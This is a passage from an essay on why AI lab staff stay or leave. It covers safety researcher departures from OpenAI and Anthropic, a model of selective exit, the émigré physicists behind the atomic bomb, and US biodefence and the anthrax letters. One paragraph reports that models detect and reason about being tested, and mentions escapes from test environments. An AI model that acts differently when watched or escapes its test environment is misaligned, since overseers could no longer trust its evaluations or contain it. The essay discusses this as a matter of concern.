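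Adler's remark describes his acquaintances, and nobody has polled the AI safety community on the question. The quarrel does show that the community no longer roughly represents Anthropic's staff, as it did when the company hired mostly from it.

### The OpenAI departures

In late 2020 and early 2021, the group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's alignment work and helped develop training on human feedback, also left and started a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

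The next large wave of departures came in 2024. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, had already resigned. In August 2024, he told Fortune that the number of people at the company working on long-term AI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

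Kokotajlo is a critic of the company, and working in safety is an imperfect sign of concern about AI risk. Still, a team losing nearly half its people while the company grows is good evidence of selective exit, where one kind of person leaves faster than the rest.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, followed in August. If such people were worried, their moves lowered the share of worried staff at OpenAI and raised it at Anthropic, but did not change the total across the frontier labs. This is one reason Anthropic's staff might have signed the July 2026 statement at a higher rate than OpenAI's. Christiano and Kokotajlo left the labs altogether.

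### Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in the spring of 2026 and left the industry four months later. He announced his departure in a thread of seven posts. According to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), the thread drew 169 million views within five days, 28 times the audience for Leike's resignation.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful (both passages are quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it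 fake.

In the thread, Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He was more measured in an interview the next day, saying he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors but feared what the pressure would do later. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest, so he gave up all of them. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which gives him a financial reason to want the industry to prosper and makes his warning somewhat more credible.

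Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed. His post, which VandeHei and Allen reproduce, put the chance of AI killing everyone at ">10% within the next decade". CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported this correctly. CNN's *'Gambling with our lives': Another AI employee quits over safety concerns* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported it as under 10%, possibly because someone there misread the symbol.

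CNN also reported that Hubinger soon posted a clarification, pointing to Anthropic's risk report, which finds little chance that present models could gain that kind of power. This is compatible with the original statement, which concerns systems that companies might build in ten years.

Coxon and Hubinger both think the danger is real, so disagreement over the main facts can't be why they made different choices. Even Dario Amodei, as quoted by paddo, said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and then published a plan to keep building.

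Their jobs are a better explanation. Coxon helped to make models more capable, so when he left, he stopped adding to what he feared. Hubinger looks for ways to make models safe, so his leaving would reduce safety work, which he thinks the world has too little of. He also wrote that he believes Anthropic is trying its best, which is a judgement about his employer rather than about AI.

Job type doesn't generally predict who leaves. In 2024, safety researchers left OpenAI after they lost confidence in the company's leaders. Safety researchers who worry about AI risk have a reason to stay while they trust management, but they lose that reason if they stop trusting it.

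### How fast selective exit works

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 400 of whom are worried about AI risk, and it hires no one new. Each year, 20% of the worried employees and 10% of the others leave. After one year, 320 worried employees and 540 others remain, so the worried share falls from 40% to 37%. After five years, it is 27%.

The general rule concerns the odds, meaning the number of worried staff for each unworried one. If worried people leave at a yearly rate *w* and the others at a rate *u*, then each year

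new odds = old odds × (1 − *w*) ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here the multiplier is 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. The odds start at 400 to 600, or 0.67, and fall to 0.37 after five years.

Hiring slows the fall in the share of worried staff but doesn't undo it. If the lab replaces everyone who leaves and 40% of the replacements are worried, the share eventually settles at 25%, because the worried recruits stay for five years on average and the others stay for ten.

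Resignations have little time to change the share of worried employees in a fast-growing company. If Kedrosky is right that the typical Anthropic employee has been there for nine months, these leaving rates would lower the worried share of a group of recruits only from 40% to about 38% in that time. Zarkesh also says that few people leave Anthropic. If so, recent hiring has shaped its present staff far more than resignations have. Selective exit probably mattered more at OpenAI, where many members of a small group of safety researchers left at once.

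### What working at a lab does to belief

Much larger shifts could come from people who stay and change their minds. One likely cause is that lab staff receive part of their pay in company shares, so bad news about the company costs them money. According to Nolan, Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading to much closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Anyone with most of their savings in those shares has a motive to believe reassuring arguments.

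Giving the shares away doesn't entirely remove the motive. Before Vendrov joined, a recruiter asked him whether he would pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had done. He couldn't tell whether the offer depended on his answer, and he said yes. The pledge removed most of his private gain from a high share price. But someone who cares about doing good still has a reason to want pledged shares to rise in value, because the charities will receive more, so the pledge protects less against wishful thinking than against greed.

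Good colleagues can also weaken doubts. By November 2022, his second month, Vendrov had noticed that he wasn't very motivated. The company was pursuing dull products such as automated customer support to raise money for bigger models, and he didn't see how its method for making assistants helpful, honest and harmless would work on much more capable systems. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism, so he told himself to be more open-minded and set his doubts aside.

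In December a friend told him that he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, but he kept losing arguments at work and concluded that he needed better arguments. When he complained that he couldn't work on the projects he believed in, his manager advised him to work longer hours so that he could do those too. In his account, nobody forbade him to disagree, but he was a junior employee among clever people who had thought about the subject for longer, so it seemed reasonable to assume that he was the one who was wrong.

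Zarkesh describes a subtler pressure on Anthropic's staff to think badly of OpenAI and China. Part of Anthropic's case for racing is that it doesn't trust others to lead, so the more charitably its staff judge a competitor, the harder it becomes to defend their own work. That is painful for people who think of themselves as altruists. Coxon similarly told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Zarkesh had doubts before resigning, but recognised the full extent of this motivated reasoning only afterwards.

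Working at Anthropic did not make anyone in these accounts less afraid of AI, but it did soften doubts about the company. Fear of AI is compatible with trust in Anthropic, because the more dangerous the technology seems, the more it seems to matter that a careful company leads. A survey of staff would miss this change if it covered only extinction and not whether the lab's existence makes the world safer.

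People who have left are not neutral either. In the three months after resigning, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, members of the AI safety community and journalists. Such contacts can shape a person's beliefs as much as former colleagues did. Anyone who gives up a job like that also wants the decision to look right. Contented former employees have less reason to publish essays about their old employer.

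Close contact with strong models seems to increase fear of AI itself. Coxon told Mills that models can now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it, and that this was once science fiction but is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This and the pressure to race finally made him leave. VandeHei and Allen spoke with dozens of people at the labs over several months and found them increasingly spooked. They noted that staff see models the public hasn't seen yet. Samuel Marks cited escapes from test environments like the one OpenAI disclosed in July.

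His remark that senior staff worry more seems to support this explanation, since senior people presumably learn more about unreleased models. But senior people at Anthropic are also more likely to have joined early, when the company hired mostly from the AI safety community, so they may already have been worried when they arrived. Comparing senior people who joined recently with junior people who joined early could separate the two effects.

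The typical Anthropic recruit probably becomes more frightened of AI and more confident in Anthropic after a few years there. This is a guess based on a handful of accounts, and it may be wrong for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where fewer people have described their experience in such detail.

### The people left outside

Every worried expert who joins a lab is one fewer available to criticise labs, test their models independently or write the rules they must follow. Some of this loss is hard to avoid, because charities and governments can't match the pay. Vendrov's *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) suggests another cause, arguing that people at the company want to look good to the thinkers they admire, "which is why they keep hiring them!" That is one former employee's reading of other people's motives.

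People who stay outside may hold back too. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was "a real risk" that many in the AI safety movement were too cosy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much. Similar criticism appeared earlier in *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), for which McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the community had made. Common answers included fuelling a race by supporting the leading AI companies, and too little independent thought. The sample wasn't representative, and the experts reached no consensus. Some named the opposite mistake of campaigning for an unhelpful pause.

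Donations of Anthropic stock could make the dependence worse. If the company's founders and early staff keep their pledges, they will give a great deal of its stock to charity, and some of it may reach groups that work on AI safety. Those groups would then have a financial interest in a company they ought to watch.

Some donors now fund another kind of outsider, people who make videos and other material about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley spent eight weeks supporting experienced online creators, most of whom were new to the subject. Creators like these can reach millions of people but can't check whether a lab's safety tests are any good.

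Defenders of the labs can reply that many of the best people working outside them developed their skills there. Jeffrey Ladish left a job as a security engineer at Anthropic in 2022 and started Palisade Research, which studies how AI can evade human control. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR, which measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete. Christiano became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, both formerly of OpenAI, took senior posts at its British counterpart. Governments would have struggled to find people who knew how to examine a frontier model if they had refused to hire anyone from the labs.

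Former insiders do have handicaps. Vendrov left out of his memoir whatever he thought would break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Insiders' knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and Vendrov says he has very little idea of what now goes on at Anthropic. Some, like Coxon, still own shares in a former employer. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused anyway. OpenAI later dropped the threat.

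The reply also depends on how many people leave labs for outside organisations. If a lab employs 500 safety researchers, 5% of them leave each year, and one in five of those joins an independent critic, evaluator or regulator, such organisations gain five people a year from the lab. They lose people overall if the lab hires more than five a year from them, though those who come back from the lab may know more than those who left for it. A quarrel like the one at OpenAI can lead more people than that to leave within months, but some of them, like Leike, go straight to another lab.

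## The émigré physicists and the atomic bomb

When Sam Altman proposed what became OpenAI to Elon Musk in 2015, he compared it to the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Several of the physicists who pressed for that programme were refugees who feared that Germany would get a bomb first. Unlike the story of the AI labs, theirs is over, so historians can trace what they did once that danger had passed.

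### Szilard tries to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Berlin by train on 30 March 1933 with his savings hidden in his shoes, according to The New York Review of Books. Later that year, in London, he worked out how an atomic explosion might happen. If a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, struck a nucleus and made it release two neutrons, those could strike two more nuclei and release four, and the number could keep doubling. The eightieth doubling alone would reach about as many atoms as half a kilogram of uranium contains.

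Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history that draws on the physicists' own papers, treats this as an attempt to control what others did with the idea. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard mainly hoped to interest the British authorities in funding research. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Katja Grace's study of Szilard, leaves his motive open and finds that the patent achieved neither aim. If Wellerstein is right, Szilard was trying from the start to develop the technology as well as contain it.

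In 1935 Leo Szilard suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues disliked secrecy, suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work. They were right about the physics, since nobody then knew of a nucleus that could sustain one.

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei in two, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy because its race laws affected his Jewish wife. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst.

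In March 1939, both men's experiments at Columbia University showed that fission released about two neutrons, barely enough for a chain reaction. German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia as the physicists were finishing their papers. The physicists submitted them but asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi still objected to the delay but deferred to the majority. Leading British physicists promised their support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with the plan despite his doubts.

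The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, promising a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to him but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. When a cable finally arrived, Joliot refused to hold back further results. His team disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing the funding for their nuclear power work if others published first.

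On 22 April, Joliot and his colleagues reported between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart traces official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to that paper. Joliot was as alarmed by Hitler as Szilard was, but he published, partly because he expected somebody else would.

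Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. Szilard wanted to withhold the result. Fermi lost his temper, but an older colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep it secret. German physicists then mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. MIRI more cautiously judges that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that it fell far behind for other reasons too.

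By that summer, American physicists were screening papers on fission without any government order. Szilard had suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, because they had yet to make their names.

### From the Einstein letter to the Manhattan Project

While Szilard was trying to hide fission research from Germany, he was also asking the American government to support it. In July 1939 he and another Hungarian refugee, Eugene Wigner, consulted Albert Einstein. Einstein signed a letter, dated 2 August, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Alexander Sachs, an economist with access to Roosevelt, took the letter to him that autumn. The official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, lists Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller among those at the first meeting of the resulting Advisory Committee on Uranium,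 held on 21 October.

The committee did little. Wellerstein says its only job was to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible during the war, and that by 1941 the American view was that bombs were probably too difficult.

Two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch from Austria and Rudolf Peierls from Germany, had already found reason to think otherwise. Physicists had generally imagined a bomb containing tons of natural uranium, which is mostly uranium-238. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a pound of pure uranium-235, the rare isotope that fissions easily, would sustain an explosion. Their figure was far too low, but the true amount was still small enough for an aircraft to carry.

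The Frisch-Peierls memorandum also warned that Germany might be building such a weapon and that no shelter would protect people from it. Frisch and Peierls saw no defence except the threat of retaliation with a similar bomb. They thought Britain might not want to use one, because radiation would kill so many civilians, but should still begin work at once.

The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the claim. According to the encyclopaedia article *S 1 Executive Committee*, the committee's July 1941 report concluded that a bomb containing 25 pounds of uranium-235 was feasible in as little as two years. Britain sent the findings to Washington, where the chairman of the uranium committee failed to pass them on. A British emissary went to the United States to find out why, and persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research. Roosevelt approved a larger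 programme on 9 October 1941. In late 1942 Bush asked for full production, which he estimated would cost $400 million but which eventually cost $2 billion.

### Barred from radar

Besides fear of Hitler, British security rules may help explain why refugees were so prominent in this work. In 1939 the most urgent scientific job in Britain was radar, and the rules kept "enemy aliens" out of it. Frisch and Peierls both worked at Birmingham, where colleagues were building a powerful new radar transmitter that the two men weren't supposed to know about. They had time for fission because the state had barred them from other war work. This exclusion could have produced a bomb project full of refugees even if they had been no more worried than anyone else.

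Exclusion explains why the two men were available, but not why they wrote a secret warning to the government instead of a journal paper on uranium. They did that because of what the calculation implied about Germany.

Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany who taught at Cornell University, became an American citizen in 1941 and went to work on radar once he had security clearance. He doubted that an atomic bomb was practical and joined the bomb project only after he changed his mind. He seems to have gone where he thought he could do most to win the war, which suggests that fear of Germany was not the only thing that drew refugees to fission.

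Szilard is the clearest case of self-selection. He had worried about the bomb for years before there was a project, and nobody had assigned him the problem. Of the refugees, Fermi fits this pattern least. He thought the danger was remote and disliked secrecy, yet he led the construction of the first reactor. His interest in the physics would have been enough to draw him in.

Some physicists who had good reason to fear Hitler refused to join Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Lise Meitner had escaped from Berlin in 1938 and, with her nephew Frisch, had given the first physical explanation of fission. When the British invited her to join their scientists at Los Alamos, she said she would have nothing to do with a bomb. Isidor Rabi, an American physicist, turned down a senior post there. He thought radar mattered more to the war, and he didn't want three centuries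 of physics to culminate in a weapon of mass destruction. He did occasionally advise the laboratory.

No list exists of everyone who was invited to join the project, so nobody can calculate what share of the invited refugees accepted. Individual histories suggest that fear was decisive for the few who raised the alarm, but was one reason among several for the much larger number who joined once the project had money and famous leaders.

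### When the German bomb disappeared

Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in June 1942, before the Americans began large-scale production. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons: the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war; the labour and materials were needed for other weapons; and Werner Heisenberg, their leading scientist, couldn't guarantee that an explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The Allies didn't know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans had got no further than early experiments.

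In 1939, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat feared that someone would put the idea of an atomic bomb into practice, but "the thought that I would do it did not occur", as The Independent quotes him. He joined the bomb project because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

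Rotblat had begun to doubt the Manhattan Project's purpose in March 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day to hold down the German army. He stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", as quoted in the biographical essay *Joseph Rotblat*. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to leave.

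Security officers produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve 1944. Belfield quotes a different version from Daniel Ellsberg, in which officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he talked. Rotblat mentions no such threat in his own account.

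Rotblat later recorded why others had stayed. Most often they cited scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that all these people had a social conscience but were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide what happened to their work.

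This is one man's recollection, published forty years later, and he had a reason to be harsh about those who stayed. But Richard Feynman, who stayed, gave a similar account of himself. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Feynman told the BBC that in the rush to finish the work, he forgot to think about why he had joined.

Not all of them knew what Rotblat knew. A reader's comment on Belfield's essay claims that the same information was available to every scientist at Los Alamos, but in June 1945 a group of scientists in Chicago wrote that they had lived in "constant apprehension" of a German bomb until the last day of the European war. The army restricted what each scientist could learn, so many may have believed they were still racing Germany. That reason for continuing ended when Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, but the work went on for another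 three months, and apparently nobody left in protest.

The army had never seen the project as only a defence against Germany. In May 1943 its planners were already discussing a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945, an official asked Groves whether anyone was reluctant to use the weapon. Groves had heard no such rumours, and he warned that backing out would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work. He wrote in his note of the conversation that Germany's defeat would end the race but not "the necessity for going ahead".

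### The Franck Report, the petition and the poll

The people who asked for restraint mostly worked at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had designed the first reactors. In 1945, while Los Alamos was still racing to assemble a bomb, the Chicago laboratory had already finished its hardest tasks, so its scientists had time to think about the future. They organised discussions even though the army had told them to meet only in twos and threes.

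Szilard again tried to reach Roosevelt, preparing a memorandum to warn him of an arms race, and Einstein wrote asking the president to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April before opening the letter. Szilard then took his case to James Byrnes, President Harry Truman's choice for secretary of state. Szilard remembered Byrnes saying that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable in eastern Europe.

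On 11 June a committee of seven scientists under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, sent the government a longer argument. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that an unannounced attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to foreign observers in a desert or on a barren island. Otherwise, the committee thought, an arms race would begin by the following morning, and other countries might overcome the American lead in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

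Three of the seven (Franck, Szilard and the text's drafter, Eugene Rabinowitch) had come to America as refugees. They explained why the bomb's creators would hesitate to use it, odd as that might seem. They had wanted it quickly because they feared that Germany would use one without moral restraint, and Germany was now defeated.

The report came too late. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible. Historians cited by Byers think Truman made up his mind that day. Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes the Chicago scientists as responding to the committee's recommendation, but Byers suspects that Arthur Compton, the physicist who oversaw the laboratory, had kept it from them.

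A panel of four physicists, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton, considered whether to demonstrate the bomb. Five days after the Franck Report, they told the government that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They added in Compton's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems.

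In July the laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled its scientists at Compton's request. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff of the sections he polled:

| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
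| Hold an experiment in America with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Daniels dated the vote to Thursday 18 July, but 18 July was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) places the vote before the first bomb test on 16 July, so it probably took place on 12 July.

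Both sides could cite the result. 87% chose one of the first three options, all of which allowed the bomb's eventual use in war, but 72% chose some kind of demonstration first. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean an attack on an empty harbour or on a city. When Washington asked Compton for his view on 23 July, he said that he voted with the majority, and that the bomb should be used no more drastically than was needed to bring about surrender.

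Szilard's petition of 17 July was more moderate than his first draft, which had opposed any use of the bomb. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people at Chicago signed, including research assistants, biologists and junior chemists. Wigner signed, but few of the others were refugees. Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that produced uranium-235.

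Nobody at Los Alamos signed Szilard's petition because Teller never circulated it. He had meant to, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in. The Chicago copy went from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy, then to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Few signatories worked on weapons after the war. Some couldn't get security clearance, and others no longer wanted to do that work.

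Szilard had helped create the secrecy that helped defeat the petition. Wellerstein traces the army's secrecy system back through Bush's civilian organisation to the physicists' voluntary censorship of 1939 and 1940. The rules that kept results from Germany later prevented the scientists from learning what their government planned and the public from hearing the scientists' objections.

### How much the émigrés changed

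Popular histories usually start the Manhattan Project with Einstein's letter, and the Nuclear Museum calls Szilard instrumental in starting the project. Wellerstein thinks a committee like the one the letter prompted would soon have appeared anyway, and that the date of the first bomb would hardly have changed. He gives most of the credit to Bush, who had the power to turn a small investigation into an industry.

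Even if Wellerstein is right about the letter, refugees may still have mattered a great deal. Bush acted because the British convinced him that a bomb was practical, and the British had taken up the question because of Frisch and Peierls. On Wellerstein's account, then, much of the credit shifts from one pair of refugees to another. Somebody else would eventually have done Frisch and Peierls's calculation, but American scientists had not done it convincingly by mid-1941.

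A short delay could have had a large effect. The American government's bombing survey concluded after the war that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without atomic bombs or an invasion. Historians still dispute that, but if the survey was right, a bomb ready six months later would have come after the war ended. Congress might then have balked at the expense, which in the peak year reached 0.4% of the American economy. Belfield suggests that the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. A few years is a safer guess, because the Cold War would soon have given America and the Soviet Union new reasons to build them.

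Insiders had much less effect on the bomb's use, at least when they wanted restraint. Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue in a report that scientists could reliably affect such decisions only by becoming decision-makers themselves. Langosco (2022), reviewing the report in *Linkpost*, accepts a weaker version, that people who want influence must understand the institutions they work in. Four physicists had influence in June 1945, when they told the government what it already wanted to hear. It is harder to say whether the government would have listened if they had recommended a demonstration.

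Scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. Many lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. They failed to get international control.

### What carries over to AI labs

Szilard and Peierls recommended a bomb for much the same reason that Altman proposed OpenAI. Each believed that the technology was coming, that the wrong people might get it first, and that his own side should therefore hurry. AI companies still reason this way about one another. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made much the same argument that Joliot had made about publishing when he explained why the company dropped its promise to pause. *The AI Race*, an unsigned Futures Garden essay, quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors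 are blazing ahead".

Belfield's main warning is that the rival may not be racing. His second example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Ellsberg was then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force. He worked seventy-hour weeks and didn't join the pension plan because he didn't expect to live to collect it. When a former adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, he answered that he would do the work unpaid. Belfield was writing for people who worry about AI, and he expected them to recognise this atmosphere. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, against about forty American ones.

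Two examples can't show that experts usually overrate their rivals. One reader pointed out that Belfield's essay also mentions an error in the other direction, when Americans expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not a general law. Another reader objected that in 1939 a small chance of a Nazi monopoly justified great effort, and Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin.

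AI labs today run little risk of racing against a rival that isn't close, because their competitors sell models that anyone can test. The physicists in Chicago had no such way to check Heisenberg's progress on a reactor. The risk was greater in 2015, when Musk feared that DeepMind would soon win and rule the world. More than ten years later, it has not. In that respect, OpenAI's founders resemble the physicists who raced to build a bomb before Germany, when Germany was not about to build one.

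Rotblat's colleagues matter more to the AI comparison than Germany's slow progress does. Their original reason for joining disappeared, but by then they had other reasons to stay. Staff who joined an AI lab to keep one rival from winning could end up in the same position, with interesting work, admired colleagues and, unlike the physicists, company shares. They may not notice when their original reason goes, because a rival AI company's defeat won't have a clear date, as Germany's surrender did. If one rival falls behind, they can cite another as their reason to stay.

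The comparison is weaker here because AI lab employees have more freedom than the physicists did. The physicists worked for a state at war, under laws that made disclosure a crime. Rotblat had to lie about why he was leaving, whereas Jacob Coxon could explain his resignation from Anthropic to millions of people the same day. Lab employees can also move to a competitor or start one, which no physicist at Los Alamos could do. If many of them acted together, they might therefore achieve more than the failures of 1945 suggest. On the other hand, the bomb's only customer was a government that could have decided not to use it, while AI companies have many customers and no one person can make that decision for all of them.

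The largest difference is in what people feared. An atomic bomb is a weapon by design, and with rare exceptions, such as Heisenberg's worry about the atmosphere, the physicists expected it to do what its owners wanted. They worried about who would own it. Building an Allied bomb was a sensible response because it could deter a German one. People concerned about AI risk mostly fear that nobody will control the AI, and a second uncontrolled AI wouldn't deter the first.

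## Biosecurity researchers and the pathogens they fear

A dangerous microbe is a better analogy than an atomic bomb for the AI that people fear, because it can spread without anyone's permission and kill the people who made it. Biosecurity researchers try to prevent epidemics that start with an attack or a laboratory accident. Some of them handle the pathogens they fear, or make them more dangerous, to prepare defences. Other scientists have become afraid of their own research and stopped it.

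### The growth of American biodefence

Less than a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone began posting anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Congress responded by increasing funding for biodefence. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which pays for much of the country's research on germs, spent about $50 million on biodefence in 2001 and was spending more than $1.5 billion a year within three years.

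The US government classifies the most dangerous germs and toxins as select agents. A laboratory that keeps them must register with the government, and everyone who handles them must pass an FBI background check. In 2008 a commission created by Congress reported that the government had cleared about 400 facilities and nearly 15,000 people.

Fear of another attack clearly caused this growth, but mainly by influencing the politicians who set the budget. In 2005 more than 750 microbiologists complained in an open letter that biodefence was taking money from research on germs that made far more people ill. By their count, grants to study a few feared but rare diseases, such as anthrax and plague, had risen from 33 in the five years before 2001 to 497 in the following four. Nobody can train that many specialists in four years, so many of the grants must have gone to scientists who had been studying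 something else.

Those scientists may have been frightened too, since the attacks changed both fears and funding at the same time. Later events suggest that money mattered more than fear. By the end of the 2010s, biodefence budgets had levelled off and the number of registered facilities had fallen to about 250, though stricter security rules had also made the work more tiresome.

The threat was real. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to make them. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who moved to America in 1992, said he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after inspecting American sites in 1991 and finding no weapons programme. Like the physicists who raced Germany, he had helped to build a weapon partly out of fear of a rival that wasn't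 building one. Biodefence can encourage the same mistake, because research on defending against a pathogen looks much like research on using it as a weapon.

### The anthrax letters

The FBI concluded that an American biodefence researcher sent the 2001 anthrax letters. It blamed Bruce Ivins, who had spent two decades working on anthrax vaccines at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

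The scientific part of that case was weaker than the FBI had claimed. After an 18-month review, a National Research Council panel found the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The panel did not contradict the FBI's view that Ivins was responsible. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* has a precise title, since the FBI also relied on ordinary detective work, such as records of the hours Ivins spent alone in his laboratory at night. Some of his colleagues never believed he did it.

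Ivins had turned to anthrax after spores leaked from a Soviet military plant in 1979 and killed at least 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Fear may have drawn him to the work, but the army's interest in a vaccine would explain the move equally well. Investigators suggested that he sent the letters to revive his troubled vaccine programme. If they were right, he created demand for his own work, but nobody can now confirm the motive.

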